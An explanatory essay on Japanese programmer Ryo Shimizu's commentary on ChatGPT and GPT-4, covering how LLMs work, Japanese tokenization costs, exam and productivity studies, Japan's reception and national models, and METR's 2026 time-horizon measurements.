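# Ryo Shimizu's 2023 commentary on ChatGPT and GPT-4 for Japanese readers

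## Shimizu and the arrival of ChatGPT in Japan, to mid-March 2023

Ryo Shimizu (清水亮, born 1976) is a Japanese programmer, company founder and author who writes about artificial intelligence for a general Japanese readership, often under his online name, shi3z. The American company OpenAI opened its chat service ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and released GPT-4, a stronger model, on 14 March 2023. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and GPT-4 is one such model. Shimizu's 2023 commentary bears on how far these models can reason and how they would affect programming and knowledge work, meaning paid work that produces text, analysis, code or decisions. People well beyond Japan were asking the same questions that year.

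### From game consoles to AI

Shimizu came to AI from games and gadgets. As a student at the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, he helped develop the operating system for a Microsoft game console. He joined the internet and games company Dwango in 1998, became vice president of its North American arm, and left to found UEI (Ubiquitous Entertainment) in 2003. Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that looks for software talent, named him a "genius programmer/super creator". The technology site TechWave used that title to introduce him on an early podcast.

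The enchantMOON, a handwriting tablet that UEI put on sale in 2013 for 39,800 yen, best shows what Shimizu was after in those years. It started up to a black, empty canvas. In a preview, Masuda (増田) wrote that a user could draw a circle and write "camera" inside it to turn the circle into a viewfinder. The tablet recognised handwriting and could search the web with it. Users could link any page to any other and program what the link did, either in JavaScript or by snapping blocks together on the screen. Shimizu told Masuda that the name came from a visit to NASA in Houston, where the Saturn rocket had struck him as surprisingly small for something that reached the Moon. He hoped a compact device might stretch human abilities in the same way, and he imagined owners one day writing a program for their air conditioner on the tablet and sending it across. Masuda thought the device went beyond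 the Dynabook, computer scientist Alan Kay's idea for a personal computer. His article is an admirer's launch preview, so it is better evidence of Shimizu's aims than of how well the tablet worked. Chatbots would later serve the same aim of programming for people who are not programmers, but in a completely different way.

Shimizu's later work included Ghelia (ギリア), an AI company, and books that explain AI and programming to lay readers, such as *Yoku wakaru jinkōchinō* ("Understanding AI"). He published shorter pieces as shi3zblog on note, a Japanese platform where individuals post free and paid articles, and in a column in WirelessWire News, an online trade publication.

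### What he thought in 2017

Shimizu set out his pre-ChatGPT views in the article *Deep Learning's Rise Leaves Japan Playing AI Catchup*, which nippon.com published in Japanese on 30 March 2017 and in English two weeks later. He was then running UEI, and he wrote as an impatient outsider to the universities.

Shimizu used his own scheme to divide AI into generations. The first was the broad early idea of machine intelligence associated with Alan Turing, which already included neural networks. The second was the study of signals, information and logic, where he placed more than 90% of AI researchers, in Japan and elsewhere. The third was deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on vast amounts of data. He complained that Japan had staffed its laboratories for the second generation just as the third took over. He wrote that hardly any Japanese university had a dedicated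 deep learning researcher, and that many of the professors leading the new programmes were close to novices themselves.

Shimizu supported his argument with two cases, translation and Go. In translation, Japanese researchers had put most of their resources into analysing the structure of language, believing that intelligence could be understood logically and then rebuilt. In November 2016 Google switched its translation service to a single neural network that learned from examples of translated text, with no hand-built grammar, and the quality improved sharply. Shimizu concluded that researchers in Japan had to accept that this might be the way forward or continue down a dead end. In Go, earlier programmers had given their software rules and tactics, but it never reached the level of the best professionals. AlphaGo, from Google's DeepMind, learned from game records and from playing against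 itself, and in March 2016 it beat the leading South Korean player Lee Sedol 4–1. Shimizu noted that his old university closed its computer Go tournament a year later.

Shimizu gives no source in the article for the 90% figure or for his claim about universities, which was surely too strong, since the University of Tokyo had a well-known deep learning group under Yutaka Matsuo. He dates Japanese interest in thinking machines to the mid-1980s, which leaves out Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, a direct ancestor of the networks that now recognise images. He also wrote that DeepMind pitted AlphaGo's two networks against each other. In fact, the network that chose moves played earlier versions of itself, and the second network learned to predict the winner. His best evidence for academic disdain is a single anecdote. Japan's economy ministry had asked him to help plan two sessions on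 deep learning for the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence's 2016 meeting, and one academic joked that nobody would come to a session with those words in its title.

He was soon proved right on the central point, though. Less than three months after the Japanese version appeared, Google researchers working on translation published the transformer, the network design that the "T" in GPT stands for. ChatGPT came from taking the same approach much further, with far more text and no hand-written grammar rules.

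### How an LLM produces an answer

A half-finished sentence is the easiest way into the mechanism. Kurohashi (黒橋) (2023), in *ChatGPTの仕組みと社会へのインパクト* ("How ChatGPT works and its impact on society"), used 私はりんごを (*watashi wa ringo o*). It means "I … an apple", with the verb still to come, because Japanese puts the verb last. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and the old-fashioned way to get one is to count:

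P(殴った | 私はりんごを) = (number of times 私はりんごを殴った occurs) ÷ (number of times 私はりんごを occurs)

The counts come from a corpus, a large collection of text. Suppose, with invented figures, that the opening about the apple occurs 1,000 times, followed 400 times by 食べた ("ate") and once by 殴った ("punched"). The probability that the next word is 食べた is then 0.4, and the probability that it is 殴った is 0.001.

Counting fails as soon as the text gets long. Take almost any passage of thirty words and nobody has written it before, so both counts are zero and the fraction means nothing. An LLM replaces the counts with a neural network that can estimate probabilities for text it has never met. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, and in each layer a token's numbers take in information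 from the tokens before it. At the end the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score *z*, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p(token *i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

During training, the software checks which token came next in the text and adjusts the network slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this for hundreds of billions of tokens. Nobody has to label the data, because the text contains the right answers.

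To produce an answer, the program picks one token at random, weighted by the probabilities (probably 食べた here), adds it to the end of the text, and repeats the calculation for the next token. Because it does not always pick the most likely token, the same request can produce a different reply each time, as Kurohashi showed by asking ChatGPT for a title more than once.

The same loop can answer a question. In an example from Kurohashi (2024), *AIはどうして急に賢くなったのか、これからどうなるのか* ("Why did AI suddenly get smart, and what happens next?"), the training text is a sentence that begins "Measures against Japan's falling birth rate include the following approaches". When a user later asks what Japan should do about its birth rate, the model starts its reply with 日本 ("Japan"), then の ("of"), and continues from there. It has no separate store of facts, so anything it can report about birth rates comes from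 the same adjusted numbers that produce its grammar.

### What chat training adds

A network that has only had this first training is awkward to talk to. It may well follow a question with four more questions, because many web pages are lists of questions. ChatGPT started from a version of GPT-3.5, as CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, noted soon after the launch. OpenAI had already used a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and it used much the same method for ChatGPT.

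The method starts with people writing model conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the network trains on these as it did on ordinary text. Then the model produces several answers to the same prompt and people rank them. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that fits the rankings, usually on the assumption that

P(people prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*r*A − *r*B)))

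so that equal scores mean even odds and a lead of two points means about 88%. In the last stage OpenAI's software adjusts the chat model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

Chat training thus pushes the model towards answers that human raters like. Raters prefer true answers when they can tell, but they can miss a confident, well-written falsehood, and the training has no step for looking claims up. This is part of why ChatGPT produced hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or have no source.

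A model trained to predict the next token may or may not reason, in the sense of reaching a correct answer through several dependent steps rather than recalling a text that contains it. Predicting the last line of a worked calculation, for example, may require doing the calculation. The common dismissal in 2023, "It only predicts the next token," therefore does not rule out reasoning. Finding out whether a given model does the calculation requires testing it.

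### Why Japanese cost more tokens

Kurohashi's slides cut Japanese into neat word-like pieces. OpenAI's software cut it more finely, and Japanese users paid for the difference.

Computers store text as bytes. In UTF-8, the standard encoding, an unaccented English letter takes one byte and a Japanese character normally takes three. OpenAI built its token vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a sample of text, until it had tens of thousands of tokens. The sample was mostly English, so common English words became single tokens. Frequent Japanese characters did too, but few whole Japanese words did, and rarer characters stayed split into two or three tokens.

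The English sentence "I ate an apple" is four tokens. The Japanese equivalent, 私はりんごを食べた, has nine characters and 27 bytes, and is roughly ten tokens in the vocabulary ChatGPT used in early 2023. The gap narrows a little over longer passages because each Japanese character carries more meaning, but as a rule of thumb, Japanese takes around twice as many tokens as English.

This cost developers money, though not users of the free website. On 1 March 2023 OpenAI began selling developers access to the model behind ChatGPT at $0.002 per 1,000 tokens, so the same content cost about twice as much in Japanese as in English. The limit on length probably mattered more. The model could handle 4,096 tokens at a time, including both prompt and answer. That is about 3,000 words of English or somewhat under 4,000 characters of Japanese, which is about half the length of a Japanese translation of those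 3,000 words. Replies in Japanese also came more slowly, because the model produces one token per step. Separately, the quality of the answers could suffer because the model had been trained on far less Japanese than English.

### The weeks before GPT-4

By early March 2023, ChatGPT had become a topic at ordinary professional meetings in Japan. Kurohashi, a Kyoto University professor, gave his talk on 3 March at a symposium on online teaching in universities. He works on natural language processing, the field Shimizu had criticized six years earlier. In his slides, he cited an estimated 100 million users worldwide in two months and described how the service could write slogans, titles and short compositions, summarize text, and list solutions to a problem. He gave programming five slides, more than any other use.

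Lay readers were apparently less sure what to do with ChatGPT. Ueda (上田), writing from Matsuo's laboratory in Tokyo, explained it for the Japanese Standards Association in *ChatGPTって何？* ("What is ChatGPT?"). According to the introduction to the series, many readers have probably heard of ChatGPT's impact but cannot picture it in their own jobs. The title of one of the five instalments is a question about whether readers are getting angry at ChatGPT's answers. Shimizu had been writing for this sort of audience since well before 2022.

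Web searches turn up no text or recording by Shimizu about ChatGPT dated between 30 November 2022 and 14 March 2023, so it is not known what he tried, how the model answered or what he concluded. Since he had a blog, a column and a long-standing interest in the subject, it seems more likely that the pieces are hard to find than that he wrote none.

The 2017 article is weak evidence that Shimizu may have been less astonished than most people that a larger neural network could hold a conversation, since he had already watched one overtake decades of work on grammar. But translation and Go are narrow tasks, and Shimizu did not discuss in that article whether a network trained on text could reason, write software or be trusted on facts.

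## His judgements of GPT-4, programming and knowledge work, March to December 2023

Shimizu published two books on generative AI in 2023, which probably contain his fullest account of GPT-4 from that year. Web searches found no note post, column or interview by him dated between GPT-4's release and the end of December. It is therefore not known what he asked GPT-4 to do, whether he thought it could reason, or whether he changed his mind about it. It is also not known whether he still advised people to learn to code, or what he thought of open models, which people can download and run themselves instead of paying for OpenAI's service.

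### The two books

Gentosha published 教養としての生成AI ("Generative AI as general knowledge") in its paperback series for general readers. The blurb opens with the arrival of ChatGPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 and announces an age in which all of Japan uses AI. It accuses the media of stirring up fear about lost jobs, and says that people who understand the technology's characteristics and use it accordingly are certain to become much more efficient at work and in daily life. It promises some history, recent research, advice on using AI at work and a discussion of which abilities people should now train. It also says the book will show readers what separates people who use AI from those who are used by it.

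The word "certain" may be Gentosha's and not Shimizu's, since the blurb was written to sell the book. The blurb also calls him a leading authority in AI research, which is a generous description of a programmer and company founder who had criticized the universities from outside. The general view is still probably his, because a publisher would be unlikely to advertise a hopeful, practical guide if he had written a warning.

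The other book is *検索から生成へ* ("From search to generation"), which MdN published in September 2023. Its subtitle is roughly "Where the paradigm shift brought by generative AI is heading". Judging by the title, Shimizu expected people to ask a machine to write an answer where they had once searched for a page. Such answers are harder to check, because ChatGPT often gave no source, whereas a search result leads to a page the reader can examine.

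### Could GPT-4 reason?

*Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the Japanese Medical Licensing Examination* (Takagi, Watari, Erabi and colleagues, 2023) reports how the two models did on the national exam that candidates had sat that February. The researchers left out questions with images, among others, which reduced the total from 400 to 254. GPT-4 answered 203 correctly (79.9%), enough to pass, and GPT-3.5 answered 129 (50.8%).

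OpenAI had built GPT-4 mostly from text written before late 2021, so the model could hardly have memorized the answers to the 2023 exam questions, though it could have memorized the medicine they tested. Some of the questions ask for a single fact, and others describe a patient and require several steps to reach a diagnosis or treatment. A candidate with an enormous memory and modest reasoning could do well on such an exam, so the result is strong evidence that GPT-4 knew a lot of medicine in Japanese and weaker evidence that it could reason.

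A model can also pass an exam while giving dangerous answers. Kasai, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating GPT-4 and ChatGPT on Japanese Medical Licensing Examinations*, tested the models on six years of exams, and GPT-4 passed all six. But the exam includes options that a doctor in Japan must never choose, and the models sometimes chose them, in one case by suggesting euthanasia.

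Changing the rules of a familiar task separates reasoning from recall more cleanly. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu, Ross and colleagues, 2023) does this with several tasks, the simplest of which is addition. In ordinary base ten, 14 + 26 is 40. In base nine, where a column carries at nine instead of ten, the same digits add up to 41. The method is the same, but the internet contains far more sums in base ten. GPT-4 was almost perfect in base ten and much worse in base nine, and its performance dropped similarly on other altered tasks. It still usually did better than chance on the altered tasks. GPT-4 had learned some general procedures but applied them far more reliably where it had seen many examples, so both popular positions of 2023, that it reasoned as people do and that it only recited, were too simple.

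### Programming

Shimizu's view on programming would be the most interesting, because he had spent years trying to let ordinary people program by drawing on a tablet. ChatGPT let them do it by typing a request in Japanese. He probably welcomed that, but this is a guess based on his earlier work.

Morihata gave ChatGPT, in Japanese, programming tasks typical of a first course. It solved just under 90% of cases, but it never solved some of the tasks.

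The second finding changes the meaning of the first. If ChatGPT had a 90% chance on every task and each attempt was independent, a user whose program failed could ask again, and three failures in a row would happen only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If ChatGPT instead always solved nine tasks out of ten and never solved the tenth, the average would be the same, but asking again would not help. Morihata's results lie somewhere between these two cases. For the tasks that always failed, somebody had to notice that the program was wrong and then either repair it or describe the problem differently, which a complete beginner would find hard.

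Exercises for beginners are also short, and thousands of similar ones are online with solutions, so solving them is weak evidence that a model can write professional software. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that performance fell sharply as problems got harder. On LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews, GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Even LeetCode problems are small and precisely stated, so they don't test whether a model can work out what a customer wants or change a large program without breaking it. GPT-4 could not yet replace a competent programmer, so anyone who advised against learning to code in 2023 was relying on later models being able to.

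Shimizu later took a clear position, in a 2026 interview with AIdiver, a Japanese outlet that specializes in AI. According to DeveloperZine, a site for software developers, he said that engineers are left with being human, not skill at implementation, and that psychology, general culture and ordinary kindness now count. These may be close to the abilities that his 2023 book urged people to train, but he was speaking after AI had taken over much of the writing of code, so the interview is poor evidence of what he told would-be programmers in 2023.

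### Writing, research and office work

Gentosha's promise of greater efficiency is the one 2023 claim connected with Shimizu that experiments of the same year can test fairly directly.

It held up well for short pieces of writing. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations, such as press releases, short reports and delicate emails, and offered ChatGPT to a randomly chosen half. That half took 40% less time, and evaluators who did not know who had used ChatGPT rated their work 18% higher in quality. But the tasks were brief and self-contained, and facts mattered less than they would in a research report or a legal opinion.

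Dell'Acqua, McFowland, Mollick and colleagues (2023) went further in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as thinking up and presenting a new product, consultants with the model finished 12% more tasks and worked 25% faster, and graders rated their work over 40% better. The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. It looked solvable from a spreadsheet, but the right answer depended on details in interview notes. Consultants without AI got it right about 84% of the time, compared with 60–70% for those with GPT-4.

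The blurb could be defended on the grounds that it promises gains only to people who understand the technology. But in the experiment, some of the consultants with GPT-4 had also received a short training session on how to use it, and they did worse on the difficult problem than those who had the model and no training, at roughly 60% against 70%. A book can teach more than a short session, and perhaps a better session would have spent longer on when to distrust the model. Even so, "certain" was too strong a word, because knowing how to get good answers out of GPT-4 was a different skill from knowing when its answer was wrong, and the second was harder to teach.

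Neither experiment supports the blurb's dismissal of fears about jobs. Both measured how much individuals produced over a few hours, but employment also depends on how employers respond. If a report takes 40% less time to write, a company can order more reports or employ fewer writers, depending largely on the demand for more reports.

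## Reception in Japan, and how his claims stand in 2026

### The emergency panel

Japan's Association for Natural Language Processing held a 40-minute emergency panel at its annual meeting on the afternoon of 14 March 2023, about half a day before OpenAI released GPT-4. The panel was titled *ChatGPTで自然言語処理は終わるのか？* ("Will ChatGPT be the end of natural language processing?").

Kurohashi answered yes. He said that research on parsing, summarizing, translation and dialogue systems, among other work, would be over in a few years, perhaps in one. He told his colleagues that there was no point in disparaging ChatGPT. He expected a new field to emerge that was closer to people and society and would study emotion, persuasion, the reliability of information and the education of children who grow up with AI. He wondered whether anyone would still call it natural language processing.

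Shimizu, as an outsider, had made much the same complaint about grammar-based research in 2017. Kurohashi's verdict carries more weight because he had spent much of his career working on the kind of tool he now expected to disappear, including a widely used Japanese parser.

The other panellists were more cautious. Jun Suzuki of Tohoku University had reviewed OpenAI's publications and found no paper on ChatGPT and too few measurements of how well it worked. He warned that the results of tests run between December and February might no longer hold, because OpenAI kept changing the model. He also listed its strong performance in languages other than English as a mystery.

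Hitomi Yanaka of the University of Tokyo asked whether ChatGPT understands language systematically. Anyone who understands "John loves Ann" also understands "Ann loves John", because people grasp the parts of a sentence and how they combine. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this ability in 1988 to criticize the neural networks of their day. A model that had only memorized common sentences might handle one of these two sentences but not the other. The base-nine sums that GPT-4 often got wrong later in 2023 test a similar ability.

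Miori Sagara, who runs the company Baobab, thought it a breakthrough that people could now instruct a machine in ordinary language, without programming. But she expected them to find it hard, because surprisingly few people can put their constraints into words and write logical instructions. If Sagara was right, removing the need for a programming language, as Shimizu had long tried to do, would remove only part of what kept most people from instructing computers.

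### Jobs and programming lessons

Kunihiro Ota, a vice-president of the University of Tokyo, issued a statement on 3 April suggesting that humanity might have crossed the Rubicon in the past few months. He wanted people to look actively for good uses of the technology, and for new laws and economic arrangements to go with it. Motoyama (本山) (2023), of the university's Institute for Solid State Physics, quoted him later that month in *AIを活用したソフトウェア開発* ("Software development with AI"), a talk for researchers on ChatGPT and the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Motoyama added that ethics and institutions might not be keeping up, but everyone would have to face the technology sooner or later.

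If the blurb of Shimizu's 2023 Gentosha book reflects his opinion, he agreed with Ota that people should get on and use the technology. He seems to have been more relaxed about work, as the blurb blamed the media for fear about lost jobs. Fujisaki (藤崎) (2023), a physicist at Nippon Medical School, wrote in December in *生成AIと戯れた日々 2023* ("Days spent playing with generative AI, 2023") that the once vague talk of AI taking jobs had become much clearer. He had also heard that many companies were working more efficiently, so he accepted the blurb's good news but still took the worry about jobs seriously, which seems the better position.

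Ken Sakamura, the computer scientist behind the TRON operating system, published *対話型AIがもたらすプログラミング教育の未来* ("The future of programming education with conversational AI") in the June 2023 issue of the Information Processing Society of Japan's magazine. Sakamura (坂村) (2023) reported that people had already made simple working apps by describing them to an AI in conversation. The AI made many mistakes at first but corrected them when they were pointed out. He also cited a leading American hacker who let AI write 80% of his code and had become about five times as productive.

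Such a division of labour could make the programmer at most five times as fast. Even if the AI's 80% took no time, the programmer would still have to write the other 20%, and 1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5. This calculation leaves out the time needed to read and fix what the AI wrote. It also assumes that every line takes equally long to write, although by Sakamura's account the hacker gave the AI the routine parts.

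Sakamura thought the incentive to learn programming would inevitably fall, and he expected students to start asking why they had to learn it. He gave two reasons. A programming language gives a person and an AI a precise way to discuss a program, much as a composer and a performer can work together faster if both read music. Learning one is also good training in thinking through a long procedure and explaining it clearly. The second reason is relevant to Sagara's worry, since people who can't write logical instructions could learn how by programming.

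### Japan's own models

Kurohashi had ended his slides with an appeal to build an open Japanese LLM together. He argued that ChatGPT had been trained on very little Japanese text and that Japan needed its own model for its culture and economic security. His slides also showed that this would take tens of thousands of graphics processors, a large body of good text and many engineers, more than universities or any one Japanese company could easily manage.

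By September 2023, the government and companies such as NEC, Fujitsu and SoftBank were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on Japanese language models, according to Scientific American's *Why Japan Is Building Its Own Version of ChatGPT* (2023). One group was training a model on the supercomputer Fugaku and hoped for at least 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, but the model it released in May 2024 had 13 billion. NEC had been using its own system since May 2023 and said it saved 50% of the time spent on internal reports and 80% of the time spent on internal source code. The saving on reports is not far from the 40% that Noy and Zhang measured for short writing tasks, though NEC was selling the system it was assessing.

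GPT-4 was still well ahead, even in Japanese. It came first in Rakuda, a ranking of answers to open-ended questions about Japan, and the best open Japanese model came fourth. Rakuda used GPT-4 itself to judge the answers, but other researchers had found that its judgments matched those of human reviewers 87% of the time, so the lead was probably real. Sam Passaglia, one of Rakuda's founders, told Scientific American that catching up was only a matter of resources.

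The article describes ChatGPT as translating a Japanese question into English, finding the answer and translating it back. This is wrong, because the model predicts Japanese tokens directly. The error matters to the argument for a national model. The shortage of Japanese training text was a better reason to build one.

### Evidence of his influence

Two publishers brought out books by Shimizu in 2023, and he also had a blog and a trade column. The book deals show that publishers expected him to have readers, but web searches found no sales figures or broadcasts from that year to show how many he had. Nippon.com's author profile, *Shimizu Ryō*, lists only his April 2017 article.

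There is even less evidence that others took up his views. Neither the emergency panel's slides nor the Scientific American article mentions him, and a few searches found nobody who quoted or answered him in 2023. This is weak evidence that he was ignored, because Japanese citations often appear in printed magazines and on social media, where searches easily miss them. It is also unclear whether anyone criticized his 2023 books in print, and he is not known to have replied to a critic.

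The searches also found no policy, course or product that can be traced to him. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which had asked for his help with deep learning sessions in 2016, considered *生成AI時代のエンジニアリング* (2024) ("Engineering in the age of generative AI") at a meeting on digital skills in January 2024. The paper lists two other practitioners as its interviewees on coding with AI. One of them, Shota Kiuchi, said he had 68,000 followers on X and that his programming school had taught 40,000 people. The ministry may have consulted Shimizu on other occasions.

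Kurohashi's call for an open Japanese model had a traceable effect. He made it in March 2023, became head of the National Institute of Informatics in April, and led a group there that released an open model with 13 billion parameters in October. Shimizu's commentary is known to have reached readers, but their number is unknown and no further effect can be shown.

### The October 2026 interview

Trade journalists still sought Shimizu out in October 2026, when the AI outlet AIdiver interviewed him and DeveloperZine covered the conversation in two parts. The first part is about vibe coding, which means making software by describing it to an AI in ordinary language, with little or no reading of the code. DeveloperZine writes in its introduction that in the year and a half since the term appeared in February 2025, AI has gone from making prototypes to writing a clone of a spreadsheet program in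 30 minutes. This is the magazine's claim, and it is unclear whether Shimizu has tried it himself.

The headline of the first part defines *kyōyō*, the Japanese word for broad general education, as a technique for using fewer tokens. The idea is presumably that an educated person knows the right word. Someone who has heard of double-entry bookkeeping can ask for it by name, and the model will apply a set of rules that another user would need a page to describe, probably with mistakes. The shorter request is better, and it also costs less because developers pay by the token.

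The Gentosha book also has *kyōyō* in its title, but this is weak evidence of a single idea running from 2023 to 2026. "X as *kyōyō*" is a common title formula for Japanese popular books, and the publisher may have chosen it. The title also presents AI as something an educated person ought to know about, while in the interview, education makes a person better at using AI.

The second part starts with the time engineers now spend waiting for AI to finish writing code, a task that used to be most of their job. Shimizu now ranks kindness alongside psychology and general education, and DeveloperZine summarizes it as the kindness of somebody who picks up an empty can when nobody is looking. According to the headline, companies now need engineers who can think of something for somebody else. This kindness has a practical use. An AI will build what people ask for, so it helps to have someone who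 notices a need that nobody has mentioned.

The 2023 blurb promised gains to people who understood AI's characteristics. Three years later, Shimizu instead emphasized understanding people. He may have changed his mind, or AIdiver may have asked a different question.

### What AI can do with software in late 2026

The research organization METR measures AI ability in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

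P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. *h* is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, a figure cited at the start of AXRP's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher.

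*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, 2026) estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models in November, using new and harder tasks with checkable answers. METR had estimated about five minutes for GPT-4 on an easier set. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models now usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

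Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 10). *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an early 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gave the same rate, up from about threefold annually before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

A spreadsheet clone in 30 minutes is quite believable on these numbers. The 30 minutes are how long the AI works, while METR's 27 hours are how long a person would take. A good programmer might need a few days to write a simple spreadsheet program, so the job is roughly within range. It is also easier than most jobs of that length because the model's training data includes many spreadsheets, and the prompt doesn't have to explain what one does. However, "clone" could mean a grid that adds up columns or a program that opens twenty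 years of a company's accounts without an error, and the second is far more work.

A model with a 27-hour horizon also fails half the time on tasks of that length. If β is 1, the same model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about seven hours and 25% of the time on tasks of 81 hours. Horizons this long are becoming hard to measure. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks used for its original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones.

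METR's graph alone can't show that AI will soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, though people who share it often read it that way, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where software can check an answer automatically and laboratories can train on the result. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. METR did find in November that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the gap that would keep psychology a human preserve may be closing.

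### Which skills still count

Engineers' work has changed about as much as Shimizu suggests. Boris Cherny, who created the coding tool Claude Code, no longer types prompts. He now writes loops, in which AI agents start work on a schedule, do it and check it without a person giving each instruction. Yukawa (湯川) (2026), in *「もうプロンプトは書かない」 Claude Code生みの親が明かす“ループエンジニアリング”の衝撃* ("'I don't write prompts any more'"), describes the parts of such a loop, including separate agents for making and checking, and a memory that lasts from one round to the next. A year earlier, developers had to build these parts themselves, but the main coding tools now include them. Yukawa puts the era of written prompts at just two years. He also warns that loops can use enormous numbers of tokens and run out of control.

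It is less clear that skill at implementation has stopped mattering. In *生成AIコーディングのためには結局、プログラミング能力が前提* ("Coding with generative AI requires programming ability after all"), published on 1 October, Yoshimasa (吉政) (2026) argued that AI coding is wonderful for a hobby but falls short in many ways at work. He wrote that the AI's answers match the level of the person asking, so people without skill get little out of it. He runs bodies that certify PHP, Ruby on Rails and Python programmers, so he has an obvious interest in saying this. METR's results also count against the stronger version of Yoshimasa's claim, since the models it tested do long tasks without an expert steering them. But somebody had to choose those tasks, state them exactly and build a way to check the answers, which is often the hard part at work.

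Despite their headlines, Yoshimasa and Shimizu both think that what people get from an AI depends on what they bring to it, as Sagara warned in 2023. They disagree about whether programming or a broad education is the better preparation, and the answer probably depends on what goes wrong. A broad education helps a person notice that a payroll program applies the wrong overtime rules, but it won't help much when two parts of the program write to the same record at once.

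Ryo Takano, president of the company Cloud Ace, ran into a third kind of trouble when he rebuilt the company's core internal system in five months, working with AI as the only developer. According to DeveloperZine's report of his talk, the reasons behind the design got lost because the work went so fast. His company now records those reasons and checks the code against them automatically. Knowing psychology or being fluent in Python would not have supplied reasons that nobody had written down.

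A 2026 conference session at which three engineers described their work gives some support to Shimizu's emphasis on other people. DeveloperZine reported from the session that faster coding had not been enough to sell products, and that one app that had won no customers recovered after its maker went out into the streets to meet users. This is an anecdote, and good product teams met users long before AI. Nobody seems to have tested whether kinder or better-read engineers get more out of AI.

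New engineers may find it hard to acquire either sort of skill. DeveloperZine's interview with Yoshinori Takesako, who teaches at a technical college, reports that some companies are holding back on hiring juniors and new graduates because they cost money to train. Takesako advises having enough grounding not to settle for the AI's first answer. Engineers used to get much of that grounding, and their first dealings with customers, in the junior jobs these companies are now reluctant to fill.
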